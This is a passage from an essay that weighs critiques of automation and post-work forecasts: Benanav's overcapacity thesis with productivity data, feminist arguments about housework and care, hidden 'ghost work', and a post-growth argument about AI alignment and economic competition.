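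A forecast can be true even if it serves somebody's interests, so the charge of future essentialism doesn't show that a forecast is false. Describing a trend also isn't the same as endorsing it. The AI Futures Project wants the industry to pause, and its forecasts of fast progress are conditional on nobody slowing development, so it doesn't treat the future as fixed. People who repeat the dates without that condition do treat it as fixed.

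Smith and Fressoli make a stronger argument when they describe how forecasts help bring about what they predict. As more governments and investors commit to an automated future, others feel compelled to do the same. Similarly, a rumour that a bank will fail can come true by starting a run, even though the depositors could have prevented the failure. This is a reason to debate what governments should do, but it isn't evidence that AGI won't arrive.

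Who controls the technology would matter even more after AGI, but Smith and Fressoli's answer might not work as well, because volunteers who can open up a toaster can't train a leading AI model. Smith and Fressoli admit that their movement is marginal and has no single programme, and that companies often profit from what it invents.

### Benanav's case against blaming machines

The economic historian Aaron Benanav agrees that workers are in trouble, but thinks that believers in an automated world have misidentified the cause. He set out the argument in *Automation and the Future of Work*, an essay that he developed into a book in 2020. The believers hold that machines are already destroying jobs faster than new ones appear, that this shows that a largely automated society is near, and that only a universal basic income can prevent disaster. Benanav replies with an identity:

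growth of employment = growth of output − growth of productivity

He applies it to French manufacturing. The table adds figures for the American economy outside farming in the year to the third quarter of 2026, from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish report on official data.

| Growth per year | Output | Productivity | Employment or hours |
|---|---|---|---|
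| French manufacturing, 1950–73 | 5.9% | 5.2% | +0.7% |
| French manufacturing, 2001–17 | 0.9% | 2.7% | −1.7% |
| United States, year to autumn 2026 | 2.3% | 2.1% | +0.2% |

French productivity growth roughly halved, when it should have risen if new machines had destroyed the jobs. Employment fell because output growth fell much further than productivity growth.

Benanav blames overcapacity, meaning the world can make more goods than it can sell at a profit. After the Second World War, the United States shared its technology with West Germany and Japan. Those two countries, and later many others, built factories to supply the same world market. Crowded markets pushed down prices, which cut profits, then investment, and then growth. World manufacturing output grew 7.1 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s but only 1.6 per cent a year between 2008 and 2014. No other sector replaced industry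 as a source of fast growth, because productivity rises slowly in most services. People who must work to live then take whatever jobs they can get, so the result is insecure, poorly paid work rather than mass unemployment.

The identity can't prove all this, because it holds whatever the cause. One could equally say that French factories lost jobs because productivity grew faster than 0.9 per cent. Benanav's comparison of countries is better evidence. German and Japanese firms use about 60 per cent more robots per manufacturing worker than American firms do. Yet between 1970 and 2017 manufacturing's share of employment fell from 22 to 8 per cent in the United States, but only from 29 to 17 per cent in Germany and from 25 to 15 per cent in Japan. This doesn't fully rule out robots as a cause, because Benanav explains the pattern by arguing that robots help firms take customers from foreign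 rivals, so a robot in Stuttgart may have eliminated a job in Detroit.

His claim about insecure work is also weaker than it sounds. Manche and Carbonell, who are sympathetic to him, think he overinterprets the data. In France the share of employees with permanent contracts fell only from 86.4 to 84.6 per cent between 2007 and 2017, a decade that included a severe recession.

Events since 2020 support him on overcapacity. *Global steel demand recovery to remain weak as excess capacity crisis deepens* (SteelOrbis, 2026) reports an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that the world could have made 640 million tonnes more steel than it needed in 2025. The OECD expects this excess capacity to reach 745 million tonnes by 2028. *China's export shock is pushing the global economy to a breaking point* (Ma, 2026) quotes a former American trade official who describes China's industry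 as a machine that "cannot stop and cannot slow down" and says demand won't sustain it.

The productivity figures are less favourable to Benanav. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts American productivity growth since late 2019 at 2.2 per cent a year, up from 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle. If productivity had grown by only 1.5 per cent over the latest year, hours would have had to rise by about 0.8 per cent, instead of 0.2, to produce the same output. Faster productivity growth can therefore account for part of the weak growth in hours. But manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of only 0.3 per cent in the latest quarter, much as he would expect. None of these figures shows whether AI caused the improvement. Unemployment of 4.0 per cent is also hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of jobs, though it doesn't measure job quality.

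His examples of what machines can't do are now out of date. The essay mentions self-driving cars that need human help and digital assistants that can't translate well enough to work alone. In *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?*, Benanav (2025) wrote that AI models fail at basic reasoning and cited François Chollet on their brittleness. Within about fifteen months of that article, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and GPT-6 Astra had done well on the puzzle games that Chollet's organisation designed.

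The same article makes a better point about method. In 2013 researchers estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were vulnerable to automation, but by 2020 employment had grown in most of the occupations they rated most at risk. The estimate relied on experts' guesses about which tasks a machine could do, and it ignored how employers bundle tasks into jobs. The Remote Labor Index avoids such guesses by having AI attempt real projects.

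Part of the disagreement is about what "automation" means. Benanav uses the word only for cases in which a whole type of job disappears, so an AI that did eighteen of an auditor's twenty tasks would only have made her more productive. Under his definition, AI has automated little so far. But a post-automation world doesn't require any occupation to disappear.

Benanav's account of the years before 2020 could be entirely right even if AGI arrived tomorrow. There could be a different cause in future, and he accepts that the long-predicted technology could appear at any time. His concern with demand would still apply if it did. Jacobin's *The AI Revolution Could Usher In a New Age of Stagnation* (2026) discusses a suggestion by the research firm Citrini that AI could worsen stagnation even if it works. This could happen if firms replaced workers who were also their customers and nobody else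 spent the money those workers used to earn.

### Housework and care

Many accounts of a world without work describe only a world without paid jobs. In *On Domestic Fantasies and Anti-work Politics*, Graziano and Trogal find two popular versions on the left. In one, machines supply everything. In the other, people live much as Karl Marx imagined, hunting in the morning and writing criticism after dinner. Both versions leave out who will do domestic work such as cooking.

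Their main evidence comes from the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who found that household appliances in the United States had removed much of the physical toil of housework without giving women more free time. Stoves that could cook several dishes at once led people to expect several dishes at a meal. The car added driving and shopping. Many of the working-class women who would have gained most from running water didn't have it.

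Graziano and Trogal conclude that technology doesn't determine who gets the time it saves. In the 1920s, designers in Frankfurt fitted small, efficient kitchens in which each housewife worked alone, while Vienna also put steam-powered washing machines and electric dryers into shared laundries. They therefore prefer "anti-work" to "post-work" politics. "Post-work" suggests a stage that machines will bring about, whereas "anti-work" means refusing the present division of labour, including within families.

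AI could repeat the pattern with the mental side of housework, such as planning meals and remembering appointments. If an AI could design a weekly study plan for every child, schools might start to expect parents to supervise one. Tests such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index wouldn't measure the change, because they cover only paid work. Anyone who uses them to estimate how much of a society's thinking is now done by machines leaves out a large part of that thinking.

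A defender of the post-work idea can answer that every appliance in Schwartz Cowan's history still needed somebody to run it. If a machine planned the meals, bought the food, cooked and cleaned up without instructions, rising standards would add to the machine's work rather than a person's. This is a good answer for a world with AGI and capable robots, but a post-automation world might not have such robots. Even with them, part of the objection would remain. If people still had to do the emotional part of caring for others, as Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect, and women continued to do most of it, a society could abolish jobs without changing how men and women divide care.

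### The people behind the machine

Another objection is that automation often hides workers instead of replacing them. Smith and Fressoli cite research on "ghost work", the usually badly paid job of cleaning data, training algorithms and handling what a system can't. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* reports that some companies that said AI had replaced their staff later quietly rehired them or gave the work to gig workers. The economist Servaas Storm expects AI's productivity gains to disappoint because people have to monitor it and correct its errors.

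Whether hidden work cancels out the automation depends on how many hours it takes. In the audit example, a job that once took 1,000 human hours still took 250, including the time spent checking the AI's work. Suppose that data workers also spent a million hours preparing the AI, and that firms then used it for 100,000 audits. That adds ten hours to each audit, so the total is 260 and the AI has still replaced most of the work. But if gig workers abroad also spent 740 hours correcting each draft, the total would be 1,000 again, and the firm would only have moved the work somewhere cheaper.

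As more people use a system, the work of preparing its data is spread over more uses, but the work of correcting it recurs with each use. AI already needs less correction on some tasks, though people at OpenAI still often step in on long ones. If AGI arrived, most recurring correction would end almost by definition, since a system that needed constant correction wouldn't match a skilled person. The hidden-labour objection is therefore most useful before AGI, as a check on claims that it is already here. The data workers' complaint about their pay doesn't depend on any forecast.

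Layoffs can also be misleading evidence of automation. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, notes that some companies that blame AI for layoffs seem to want to free up cash to invest in it. In such cases, workers lose their jobs because of AI even though it has not taken over their work.

### AI in a growth economy

By contrast, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, accept that AGI is coming. They belong to the post-growth school, whose members want rich countries to pursue wellbeing within environmental limits instead of rising GDP. They argue that AI alignment, the problem of making AI act in line with human intentions and values, can't be solved while the economy is organised around other goals. Companies that compete for profit have reasons to put speed before safety, and if AI made production cheaper,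 people would probably consume more and put more pressure on the environment.

They want governments to cap the energy or computing power that AI uses, and to favour human-controlled tools over agents that act by themselves. They would also replace maximising with "satisficing", which means reaching an adequate level of several things at once without pushing any to the extreme.

Their account of competition fits what happened in 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown while his company was speeding up. But profit isn't the only cause of races. The Soviet Union had no profit-seeking arms companies and still raced the United States to build nuclear weapons. If governments took over AI development, as O'Neill and colleagues suggest they might, rival states could race just as hard. A country that capped its computing power would also have to persuade the others to do the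 same.

O'Neill and colleagues give less support for their claim that training AI on the idea of endless growth could lead it to treat people as raw material. They offer no experiment, and companies train models to predict text and complete tasks, not to raise GDP. They also extrapolate METR's old seven-month doubling time to conclude that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. That treats task length as a measure of ability, the step Gregory Lewis objected to. When they write that AGI is coming, they come close to the future essentialism that Smith and Fressoli criticise.

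They also compared 417 occupations and found that, on 2013 estimates, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be the least satisfying. On 2023 estimates, this link had weakened or even reversed, because language models can do parts of well-liked jobs such as teaching and therapy. Both sets of estimates come from the kind of expert guesswork that Benanav distrusts, so they show which jobs AI might affect but don't predict which it will replace.

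O'Neill and colleagues respond that society should decide which tasks to give to machines, and that governments should guarantee people jobs in fields such as mental health, education and restoring the environment. This proposal would still make sense after AGI. Reserving such work for people would then reduce output, as it does in Korinek and Suh's simulations, but a government that had stopped pursuing growth would be more willing than most to accept the loss.
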